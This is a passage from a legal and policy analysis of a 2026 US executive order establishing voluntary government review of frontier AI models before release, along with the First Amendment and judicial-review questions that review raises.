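The order creates a category called "covered frontier models" but does not define it. Agencies must develop a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides what level of ability brings a model into the category. A developer therefore can't look up whether its next model is covered and has to ask the government.

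Agencies had until August 1 to design a voluntary framework, under which a developer could:

- ask the government whether a model is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get the model early.

In the Federal Register text, the 30 days are counted back from the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", although news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The text doesn't limit how long those partners can have the model before the public does, so a developer that follows every step could wait much longer than 30 days to release the model publicly.

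Section 3(c) disclaims any mandatory licensing, but the disclaimer covers only the section on frontier models, and section 5(a) preserves every power that agencies already have by law. The Commerce Department could therefore act against Anthropic without violating the order that contains these sections, although critics have said the June export order contradicts section 3(c). This means the disclaimer protects developers much less than it first appears to.

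Voluntary testing predates the 2026 order. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the government access to major new models before and after release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing office, later signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The center also renegotiated the two earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The order goes further by giving the government a role in choosing a model's first customers.

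### The unpublished framework

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the framework on time but would not publish it. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. An official told reporters that the White House would not share a document with everyone merely because it was unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

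Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources briefed on the White House meetings of August 4. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models and says that nothing in it restricts them after release. During the government's review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part in the review and encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they plan to release.

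The government has not published a list of participants. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and the White House said it was talking to "many more" companies. The companies at the August 4 meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Companies that were not invited have to guess what the arrangement requires.

### OpenAI's staged release

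The administration was making requests before the framework existed. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos.

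OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it gave access to around 20 companies. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it said it was limiting access at the government's request. It added that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer networks. The company accepted the limit as the best way to reach a broad release within weeks.

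OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, after saying it had received a green light from the government. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a "collaborative back and forth" with officials including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

OpenAI completed the review process in 13 days, without a published rule, a formal order or a lawsuit. Whether that is a success depends on what would have happened if Altman had refused.

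### Licensing or cooperation?

Conner makes the critics' fullest argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Under a licensing system, the government decides what standards a product must meet, who may have it and when it may go on sale. Conner argues that the administration now does all of this for frontier models without authority from Congress. Conner sees the export order against Anthropic as an "implicit threat" to every other developer, so none can safely refuse review.

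Conner also worries about favoritism. Since the list of trusted partners is secret, an administration could give one political party's campaign organization early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other, or hold back one company's model while clearing its rival's. Conner does not claim that either has happened, and accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate and that Congress may need to give Presidents a temporary power to restrict a model.

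In September, more than two dozen groups from both left and right, concerned about the framework's secrecy, asked the White House to publish it, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

The administration says that developers take part by choice and that this burdens them less than a law would. The order rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and contains no penalty for a developer that stays out. By contrast, a Senate bill from Mark Warner would make NSA review mandatory and punish companies that refused, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). An informal system can also adapt quickly as models change, while an agency may need months to write a rule.

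Developers have their own reasons to agree to review. A month before the order, Ball and Frazier pointed out that no company wants to be blamed for a wave of cyberattacks after skipping a government test. They also thought a short, fixed testing period would help developers avoid a mandatory system. OpenAI was already showing GPT-5.6 to officials before the export order against Anthropic, which suggests that fear of a similar order does not fully explain its cooperation.

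The administration has since made another voluntary arrangement. On September 29, the heads or senior executives of six companies signed an accord promising internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On December 3, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a board committee meeting on compliance by January 31, 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)).

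That accord is easier to call voluntary than the review system, because the companies' own auditors and boards check compliance and no official has to approve a release. Under the review system, a developer waits for an answer from officials, some of whom can also restrict its exports. According to the Congressional Research Service, the weakness of a truly voluntary system is that major developers can decline and leave the government unaware of what their models can do. The government therefore has a reason to pressure developers not to refuse.

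### When does a request become a threat?

The law on informal pressure comes mainly from free-speech cases. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), Rhode Island had created a commission to protect young people from harmful reading. The commission could not ban a book or fine anyone. It sent distributors notices listing books it found objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend obscenity prosecutions. Police officers then visited the distributors to ask what they had done in response. One wholesaler stopped selling the listed books and returned the unsold copies.

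Rhode Island argued that the commission only gave advice, which distributors were free to ignore. The Supreme Court disagreed because people do not lightly disregard "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution from public officials. The notices had worked as a system of censorship without the protections of a criminal trial, in which a court would have had to decide whether each book was obscene.

*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) concerned alleged pressure on insurers by Maria Vullo, who ran the New York agency that regulates them. After a 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, she met executives of Lloyd's of London, an insurance market where some business had broken state law. The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that she suggested going easier on unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true,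 described a violation of the First Amendment.

Officials can still criticize and try to persuade, even forcefully. Under *Vullo*, they cross the line when their conduct, seen in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. The Court discussed four factors that lower courts had used, none of which decides a case alone:

- the official's choice of words and tone;
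- whether the official has regulatory power over the listener;
- whether the listener took the message as a threat;
- whether the official mentioned bad consequences for refusing.

Both cases protect speech, so a developer could rely on them directly only if releasing a model, or giving people its answers, counts as speech. If neither does, the developer would have to argue that the official was using a power no statute grants.

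### Two imaginary conversations

Suppose an official at the government's testing office calls a developer a week before a launch. In testing, the office found that the new model can write working attacks on software used by water utilities. The official asks the developer to wait two weeks so the utilities can repair their systems, and offers to share the results. The developer asks what happens if it refuses. The official says the decision is the company's and the office will warn the utilities either way, and the developer decides to wait.

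That conversation is almost certainly lawful because the official gave a reason, made no threat and has no power to stop the release. The developer may have felt pressure from the test results, but the First Amendment does not stop an official from giving a company an accurate warning.

Now suppose that a senior Commerce Department official calls instead, offers no test results, and tells the developer to hold the model until the department approves its customer list. The developer says it would rather launch on schedule. The official replies that Anthropic also had a schedule and that the department can have a letter ready by Friday evening, implying that a refusal will lead to an order.

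If the release counts as speech, the second conversation probably violates the First Amendment. The official has power over the company's exports and named a specific penalty for refusing. Any reasonable executive would hear a threat. The reference to Anthropic is a large part of that threat, because everyone in the industry knows what followed Lutnick's letter.

Government lawyers would say the official was only describing a legal power that the department might use. That is a serious argument, since officials must be able to tell companies about legal risks. It would be much stronger if the official had identified a danger, named the statute and invited the company to respond. But the statute has to cover the order, and the June letter's legal basis was weak. The threat would let the department achieve the effect of a license requirement without a court deciding whether it could impose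 one. The Supreme Court objected to officials avoiding judicial review in this way in *Bantam Books*.

The government's position would be even weaker if the official had also asked the developer to stop criticizing the framework. The threat would then be aimed at political speech, so the developer would not need to prove that a model is speech.

The publicly known facts about GPT-5.6 fall between these conversations. Lutnick discussed the model with Altman on June 24, less than two weeks after signing the letter to Anthropic, and wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved it. That supports the critics on context and regulatory power. But no public account describes a threat to OpenAI, and the company called its cooperation a choice. A court would probably not find coercion on this evidence.

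The critics have better evidence in Anthropic's case. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the export controls if Anthropic broke its commitments, so the company knows that refusing to cooperate on a future release could bring back a license requirement. The government could call this an ordinary settlement, in which a regulator drops a restriction in return for promises, but that defense depends on the original restriction being lawful.

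### Why a court may never decide

A developer that agrees to a two-week delay has little reason to sue, because a lawsuit would outlast the delay and the company will need the same officials' goodwill for its next model. If it does sue, its statements about cooperation become evidence against it. Even if it wins, it may not receive compensation. After the Supreme Court's ruling in *Vullo*, an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

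In both leading cases, someone other than the company under pressure brought the lawsuit. Publishers sued over Rhode Island's notices to distributors, and the NRA sued over Vullo's pressure on insurers. A frontier AI developer would be both the company under pressure and the one claiming the right to speak, so if it does not sue, there may be no other obvious plaintiff. Customers who wanted the model sooner would face the problem that defeated social media users in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). The Supreme Court rejected their challenge to government pressure on the platforms because they had not shown that this pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, was likely to cause them harm.

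Suing over Executive Order 14409 itself would be difficult because it gives instructions only to federal officials. In August 2026, the Supreme Court dismissed several states' challenge to parts of an order on mail-in ballots, partly because the disputed sections required nothing "of anyone outside the executive branch", according to *SCOTUS tosses one of two injunctions against Trump USPS mail-in ballot rules* (2026). Government lawyers would make the same argument about Executive Order 14409, which asks agencies to design a voluntary program.

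The framework might be a better target for a lawsuit, because officials apply it to real companies. But it is secret, and Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that courts "cannot review action they cannot identify." A company left off the list of trusted partners does not know what standard it failed, and a judge can't easily tell whether the framework imposes duties or only offers help.

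### The lawsuit over the records

On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes authoritarian government, asked four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework's text, participants, terms and legal authority. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. It sued in federal court in Washington on September 1, and asked for a preliminary injunction to speed up the release, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

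On October 30, the government replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. It did have to describe each one. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the list:

| Records | Dates in 2026 | Main reasons for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | National security; a 2015 cybersecurity law; internal deliberations and legal advice |
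| A seven-page draft executive order that discusses legal authority | May 24 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI labs which trusted partners the government had cleared | June 25 to September 17 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The dates show that the government was clearing partners before the framework was finished and for weeks afterwards. They don't show what happens to a developer that gives a partner access without clearance, which would be the best evidence of whether clearance is required or voluntary.

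The government's wish to protect the partners' names is understandable, because it says the names come from developers' confidential customer lists. Its case for withholding the framework on national security grounds is weaker, because that exemption covers only properly classified information and an official called the framework unclassified in August. The exemption for internal deliberations also fits poorly if the framework is the document that officials went over with companies on August 4.

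By November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the withheld records. A complete victory for Protect Democracy would give a developer or a judge the framework's text but would not strike the framework down. If the text attached any consequence to refusing review, the government would find it much harder to argue that review is voluntary.

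## Does the First Amendment protect AI models?

The Supreme Court has not decided whether a frontier model or its answers count as speech. A developer that challenges an order on free-speech grounds usually has to show first that the order restricts speech. (Anthropic's retaliation claims over the supply-chain designation were an exception, because they concerned its public statements and not its models.) The First Amendment limits statutes as well as orders. If Congress passed a licensing law, the arguments over words like "export" and "allocate" would matter much less, but developers could still object on free-speech grounds.

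Courts may not give a single answer for a whole model, because a model involves several different things: the source code engineers write to train and run it, the weights that training produces, the developer's choices about what it learns from and how it should behave, and its outputs, such as an essay or a working program. A rule against publishing weights restricts something different from a rule about what a chatbot may tell a teenager, which restricts outputs.

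### Three levels of review

A court examines a restriction more or less closely depending on whether it burdens speech and whether officials are targeting what the speech says.

- *Strict scrutiny* applies when the government restricts speech because of its content, and most model restrictions would fail it, because the government must prove that it has a compelling goal and has restricted no more speech than it needs to.
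- *Intermediate scrutiny* applies when the government burdens speech for reasons unrelated to its message, and a carefully drafted limit on dangerous abilities would probably survive, because the government needs only an important goal and a reasonably close fit.
- *Ordinary review* applies when a rule doesn't burden speech at all, and almost any model restriction would survive it, because the government needs only a rational reason.

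A dispute over a model's hacking abilities could depend on which level of scrutiny applies. The government would argue that it is regulating what software can do. The developer would respond that a language model works by writing, and that officials can tell a dangerous answer from a harmless one only by reading it.

### Source code

The main precedents come from the 1990s, when the government restricted exports of strong encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked the State Department for permission to share an encryption program called Snuffle. According to an article in Lawfare, the department refused permission for both the source code and an academic paper describing it.

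In 1999, a divided Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Bernstein. The majority reasoned that people can read source code, and that cryptographers use it to state ideas precisely and check each other's work. It expressed no opinion on object code, the form that computers run. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case but never reheard it, so *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* is not binding precedent.

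*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is still binding precedent in the Sixth Circuit. A professor who wanted to post encryption code on his website to show how computers work challenged the export rules that restricted it. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, and compared it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. Because code also makes computers do things, the court said the rules should face intermediate scrutiny. It sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether they would pass.

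The government's side won under that test in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley had posted a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that programmers can communicate with each other through code, even object code, but it upheld the law against distributing the program because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs, not any idea the code expressed. A court could apply the same reasoning to a model that can break into a power company's network.

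People often cite these three cases to argue that all code is speech. Judge Krause (2026) rejected that idea for the Third Circuit in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a case about computer files for 3D-printing guns. She held that the First Amendment can cover code but not "purely functional code". An act is not covered just because it could communicate something. She noted that nobody has a constitutional right to kick people in the shins, even though doing so is an excellent way to convey the concept.

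Under her test, a court looks at:

- the technical nature of the code;
- how people use it;
- who is communicating with whom;
- the code's purpose;
- what, if anything, it communicates.

The gun-file publisher lost because its complaint did not include these facts. The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April (Knapp 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). The publisher has since asked the Supreme Court to review it (The Firearm Blog, *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*).

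Under all of these cases, a researcher who publishes training code so that others can learn from it has a strong claim to First Amendment protection. The claim is weak for a company that runs the same code on its own servers, because *Corley* held that a programmer's instructions to a computer are never protected speech. Protection for published training code is of limited use to frontier developers, since officials have been trying to control finished models rather than training code.

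### Weights

The case for protecting weights begins with their content. Another article in Lawfare argues that large language models are models of expressive activity, so they have a clear claim to be "pure speech" and to receive strict scrutiny, though it concedes that this is contestable. A developer could add that researchers study published weights to learn how a model works, much as programmers study each other's code. *Corley* supports this argument because the Second Circuit protected object code even though people find it very hard to read.

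The case against protection starts from the fact that no person writes a model's weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a 2024 article by a group of scholars about a California safety bill, makes this point and adds that people can't simply read the weights either. Leading experts had needed months and a great deal of computing power to begin interpreting one medium-sized model. The Supreme Court has treated conduct as expressive when someone intends to convey a particular message and an audience is likely to understand it, and the scholars think weights fail both parts of this test. Better tools for interpreting models would weaken their point about the audience but not their point about intent, because the weights would still have no author.

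Krause's test suggests that the answer could differ between releases. If a university laboratory publishes a small model's weights with a paper so that other scientists can examine how the model represents grammar, the laboratory is using the weights to communicate with other experts. But a company that sends weights to a customer that will use them to sort invoices is delivering a tool. The open release of a frontier model would fall between these examples, because some people would study the weights while most would just run them.

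*AI + 1A* (Barthold 2026), a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, bases the case for protecting AI on its outputs and on developers' training choices. It relies on *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made booksellers liable for obscene books even if they did not know what the books contained. The law would have led booksellers to stock fewer books, leaving the public with less to read. A publisher of weights could borrow this reasoning to argue that blocking a model's weights would stop the public from reading anything the model would have written. The scholars in Lawfare would reply that those outputs are not protected human expression either, so the public would mostly lose access to a tool.

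The scholars have the better argument about the weights themselves. Even if a court disagreed, it would probably follow *Junger* and *Corley* and apply intermediate scrutiny to a rule about what the weights can do. But the question remains open, and it also matters for IEEPA's exception for informational materials.

### Training choices

Developers' best precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws that restricted the ability of large social media platforms to remove or demote posts. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform engages in expression when it decides which posts to include in a feed and how to arrange them. A state therefore can't override those decisions to achieve a better balance of views. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered.

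Barthold argues that an AI developer edits in the same way when it selects training data and decides what a model should refuse to write. In early 2024, Google's image generator produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. People blamed Google for the opinions they thought the pictures reflected, and the company changed the system. In *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem*, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, makes a similar claim about system prompts and filters.

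The justices themselves were less sure about AI. Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* collects their remarks from *Moody*:

- Kagan wrote in a footnote that the Court was not considering feeds that respond "solely to how users act online", without any content standards of their own.
- Barrett asked whether a person has made an expressive choice if a platform tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and the tool decides which posts those are.
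- Alito, joined by Thomas and Gorsuch, noted that even the people who build such systems don't fully understand their decisions. "Should we at least think about this?" he asked.

Hyperdimensional counted eight justices who had expressed some skepticism. That slightly overstates the skepticism, because four of the eight had only left a question undecided, and none of the remarks were holdings.

Lower courts have begun to use the remarks. In August 2026, a federal judge in California refused to block a state law restricting personalized feeds for minors. Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* reports that Judge Edward Davila likened such feeds to "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". The government could make the same comparison for chatbots, because they write what users ask for, but it would be incomplete because developers also train chatbots to follow company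 standards.

Barthold thinks it is a mistake to look for a human choice behind each output. Jackson Pollock didn't know exactly where the paint would land, but the First Amendment still protects his paintings. In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), the Supreme Court protected parade organizers who had let almost anyone march.

*Moody* fits some training choices much better than others. A developer that trains its model to stay neutral on abortion is making a choice about views, much like an editor, while one that trains its model on more software bugs to get better at finding them is improving a product. The argument would help a developer most if officials wanted to change its model's opinions, and much less if they wanted to limit the model's hacking ability.

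### Outputs

The best argument for protecting a model's outputs rests on the reader's rights, so it doesn't require a human author. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad, because the law violated the rights of the people who wanted to read the material. Barthold argues that if Americans have a right to receive the *Peking Review*, they also have a right to receive an answer from a chatbot.

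The law professor Peter Salib argues that the First Amendment fully protects a communication only if it comes from a protected speaker. In his view, an AI system is not a protected speaker, and its developer is not speaking through it. An article in Lawfare illustrates the point about developers with ChatGPT's description of how the western corn rootworm mates, a subject OpenAI's engineers almost certainly know nothing about.

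But the two sides partly agree. Salib accepts that the First Amendment gives weaker protection to listening and to tools for speech, such as loudspeakers. The scholars in Lawfare agree that a court should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticize the government. They mainly disagree with Barthold about how strong the protection is.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) is the best-known ruling on the question. A mother sued the company after her teenage son killed himself following conversations with one of its chatbots. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. She refused, writing that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech", and cited Justice Barrett's remarks about human choice. However, she let the company assert its users' right to receive speech. The question remains open because the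 ruling came at an early stage and the case later settled.

Other judges will get a chance to answer this question. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* cites a tracker that lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* (Capriel, 2026) describes a suit in which a widow says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University. She argues that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI.

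*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) may offer a way to distinguish between kinds of AI output. Two people needed liver transplants after eating poisonous mushrooms that a reference book had described as safe. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher because fear of lawsuits would discourage people from sharing ideas. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which are technical tools that pilots depend on, like a compass. FIRE relies on the court's protection of the book, while Krause relied on its treatment of charts.

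A model's explanation of how hackers steal passwords resembles the mushroom book, while a finished program that steals passwords is more like the chart. An AI agent that breaks into a network by itself is not informing anyone. FIRE acknowledges that the First Amendment may apply differently when a system takes actions in the world.

Developers have a stronger First Amendment claim based on a model's outputs than on its weights. An order that takes a general-purpose model offline stops people from using it to write attack code, but it also stops them from using it to research an election or draft a petition. A rule aimed only at attack code would burden far less speech, and the government would have a much better chance of defending it.

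### TikTok and national security

*TikTok v. Garland* is the closest example of a court upholding a national security law against a free-speech challenge. In 2024, Congress barred companies from distributing or hosting TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, gave up control. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on January 17, 2025.

The Court assumed, without deciding, that the law burdened speech. It applied intermediate scrutiny because one of the government's reasons, that China could collect sensitive data on 170 million American users, was unrelated to what anyone said on the app. The justices deferred to Congress's judgment about that risk. The government also argued that China could secretly manipulate what users saw, which is much closer to a concern about content. The Court did not need to rely on that argument because it concluded that Congress would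 have passed the law over the data alone.

A government lawyer defending an AI restriction would compare a model's hacking ability to TikTok's data collection, arguing that both are dangers separate from any message. The comparison is reasonable, but the TikTok law had features that an AI order might lack. The law addressed a foreign adversary's control of a company, and the company could avoid the ban by changing owners. Congress had also studied the risk for years and written the law itself. The Supreme Court stressed that its ruling upholding the law was narrow.

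If a court treated attack instructions as speech, the government could cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to foreign terrorist groups in that case, even though it applied a more demanding test than intermediate scrutiny. But the ban covered only help to groups the government had named, so the case supports an order cutting off a particular hacking group much more strongly than an order cutting off every foreigner.

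### When officials must approve speech in advance

A prior restraint is a government order or licensing rule that stops speech before publication. Courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of punishment after publication, because the public never sees what officials have blocked. *Gov't hits kill switch on Anthropic! Satanologist stress-tests the First Amendment!* (2026), from the newsletter The Eternally Radical Idea, called the June export order a prior restraint because Anthropic needed the government's approval to operate "expressive systems".

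The leading case concerns the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In June 1971, the government asked courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing it. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers 6–3, holding that the government had not overcome the "heavy presumption" against prior restraints. Justice Potter Stewart could not say that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Some justices in the majority stressed that Congress had not authorized the courts to issue such an order.

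The government did better in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had pieced together from public sources and interviews. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication. He relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which expressly allowed such an order, and reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear war. The government dropped the case that September after a newspaper published similar information, and the magazine printed the article.

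Government lawyers could make Warren's argument about the weights of a dangerous model, because nobody can recall them after publication. But his ruling is a weak precedent, since it was preliminary and no appeals court reviewed it on the merits. The way the case ended also suggests that an order against an American developer would achieve little if a foreign company published an equally capable model a month later.

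### Freedman's safeguards

Some licensing systems are lawful if they include enough protection for speakers. Maryland required theaters to submit films to a state board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed one without submitting it, and the state convicted him even though it admitted that the board would have approved the film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the system had too few safeguards. It required three:

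1. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time.
2. The censor must either approve the film or go to court, and the court must rule promptly.
3. The censor must prove that the film is unprotected. The exhibitor doesn't have to prove that it is protected.

*Freedman* did not set a number of days. In a 1971 case about imported photographs, the Court interpreted a customs law as giving the government 14 days to start a court case and 60 more to finish it.

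The Ninth Circuit panel in *Bernstein* found that the encryption export rules did not adequately provide these safeguards. Officials normally had 90 days to decide on a license, but they could refer an application to the President, who had no deadline. Rejected applicants could not get a court to review the decision.

The full safeguards don't apply to every permit. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld a permit rule for large park events, though it lacked some of these safeguards, because officials did not consider what anyone would say. The rule still needed clear standards and access to a court. The government would argue that a hacking test is like a limit on crowd size. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include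 First Amendment protections. This is sensible because a legislature can't know which view the courts will take.

### Testing a licensing rule

Suppose Congress required a license to release any model that scores above a set level on hacking tests. The table compares a loosely drafted version of this law with one that includes *Freedman*'s safeguards. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Loose version | Safer version |
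|---|---|---|
| Deadline | None | 30 days, after which the developer may release the model |
| Going to court | The developer must sue after a refusal | The agency must sue within 7 days to keep blocking the release, and the court must rule quickly |
| Burden of proof | The developer must prove that the model is safe | The government must prove that it is dangerous |
| Reason for refusal | Release "would harm national security" | The model would substantially help someone carry out a listed type of attack |

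If releasing a model is speech, a licensing law with a vague standard and no deadline would almost certainly violate the First Amendment. An official could delay a model forever without giving a reason, or approve one company's model and hold back its rival's. The vague standard would be a problem even under the more lenient test in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District*.

The safer version of the restriction would have a good chance of surviving intermediate scrutiny. Scholars writing in Lawfare argue that a state may keep a model off the market if it fails a genuine safety test, even if nobody yet knows how to make such a model pass. They compare this to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it also stops protesters from burning effigies. They would object if officials deliberately set a standard that no model could meet.

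Officials might find the safer version hard to use. Thirty days is not long to test a model for rare but serious abilities, but a longer review would cost the developer more, because a frontier model can lose much of its value in a few months. The evidence may also be secret, so a judge might have to examine it in private.

If a court instead treated a model like the newspapers in the Pentagon Papers case, even the safer version might not be enough. The government would need strong evidence that the particular model would cause grave and immediate harm, and a high score on a test might not qualify.

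### Orders to disclose or retrain

A disclosure rule lets a developer release its model but compels the developer to speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that courts have traditionally been lenient when a rule makes businesses give customers "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. Since a 2018 Supreme Court case about pregnancy centers, some judges have interpreted "uncontroversial" narrowly. Courts have struck down required cancer warnings because scientists disagreed about the risk.

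xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He applied a form of intermediate scrutiny and warned that xAI might still win later. At a hearing on November 18, a Ninth Circuit panel appeared skeptical of xAI's position, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*.

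Congress could probably require developers to publish their models' scores on a standard hacking test. It would have more trouble requiring them to describe those models as a threat to humanity, because that is a disputed opinion. Requiring a confidential report to an agency should be easier to defend than either, since the developer would not have to tell the public anything.

An order to retrain a model goes further, because it makes the developer change what the model will write. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* describes how xAI raised this objection to a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, arguing that the state was forcing it to make its Grok chatbot conform to official views on fairness. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, but its own claim was about equal protection. According to AI Law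 Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026), a federal court paused enforcement, and by May 2026 Colorado legislators were working on a narrower replacement.

After *Moody*, a developer would have a strong objection to an order to retrain a model to praise the President or take the government's side on immigration. Its objection would be weaker if the order required the model to refuse requests for working attack code, because that order would concern a dangerous function more than a point of view. An order to retrain Claude to help select targets for autonomous weapons would be harder to classify. Anthropic could say that Claude's refusals express the company's values, and the Pentagon could reply that it wants a weapons system to work and does not care what Claude says about war.

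## Who can challenge a restriction, and what can a court do about it?

A developer can challenge an order issued under any statute on First Amendment grounds. Its other arguments depend on which statute the government used, because Congress set different rules for suing under each one. The rules for export orders are the hardest on developers.

| Law | Where a developer sues | What it can argue |
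|---|---|---|
| ECRA | A federal district court | The order violates the Constitution or plainly defies a specific command in the statute |
| FASCSA | The D.C. Circuit | The designation violates the Constitution or the statute, is arbitrary, lacks support in the record or skipped a required step |
| DPA or IEEPA | A federal district court | Much the same as under FASCSA |

### Why export orders are hard to challenge

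ECRA exempts actions taken under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, including that act's provisions on court review, with two exceptions (50 U.S.C. § 4821(a)). Under one of them, the Commerce Department can impose civil penalties only after notice and a hearing. A developer that broke an export order would therefore get a hearing before paying a fine, but ECRA doesn't give a developer that obeyed the order a right to a hearing.

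Because of the exemption, developers can't argue that officials acted arbitrarily, for example by cutting off Canada along with Russia. A developer can still ask for ultra vires review, in which a court decides only whether an official plainly exceeded the power a statute gives. In *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958), the leading case, the National Labor Relations Board had put professional and other employees in one bargaining unit without letting the professionals vote on it. The statute expressly prohibited this, so the professionals won.

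FedEx, which handles about 15 million packages a day, tested how far this kind of review goes under ECRA. In 2017, BIS accused it of 53 violations for carrying aircraft parts and equipment to restricted recipients in France and Pakistan. FedEx paid $500,000 to settle, then sued in 2019, arguing that the department could not punish a carrier that did not know about a violation.

In *Federal Express Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce*, government lawyers argued that section 4821 barred courts from hearing the case. Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia disagreed in 2020. He held that the section bars only lawsuits under the Administrative Procedure Act, so courts can still stop officials who exceed their powers. But he dismissed the case because ECRA did not clearly forbid what the department had done.

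On appeal, FedEx asked for a gentler standard, since Congress had closed only one route to court. Judge Millett (2022), in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce*, refused. A challenger must meet three conditions:

- Congress has not expressly ruled out all court review.
- The challenger has no other way to get the claim reviewed.
- The agency has plainly exceeded its powers and violated a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute.

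An ordinary misreading of the statute is not enough. Millett quoted an earlier judge who called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. She also gave the department extra deference because export controls concern national security.

*Loper Bright* probably doesn't make this test easier for developers to meet. Judge Millett had treated ultra vires claims as harder to win than challenges reviewed under *Chevron*, so the end of *Chevron* does not remove the stricter standard. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court also compared ultra vires claims to a Hail Mary pass.

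### How the June order would fare

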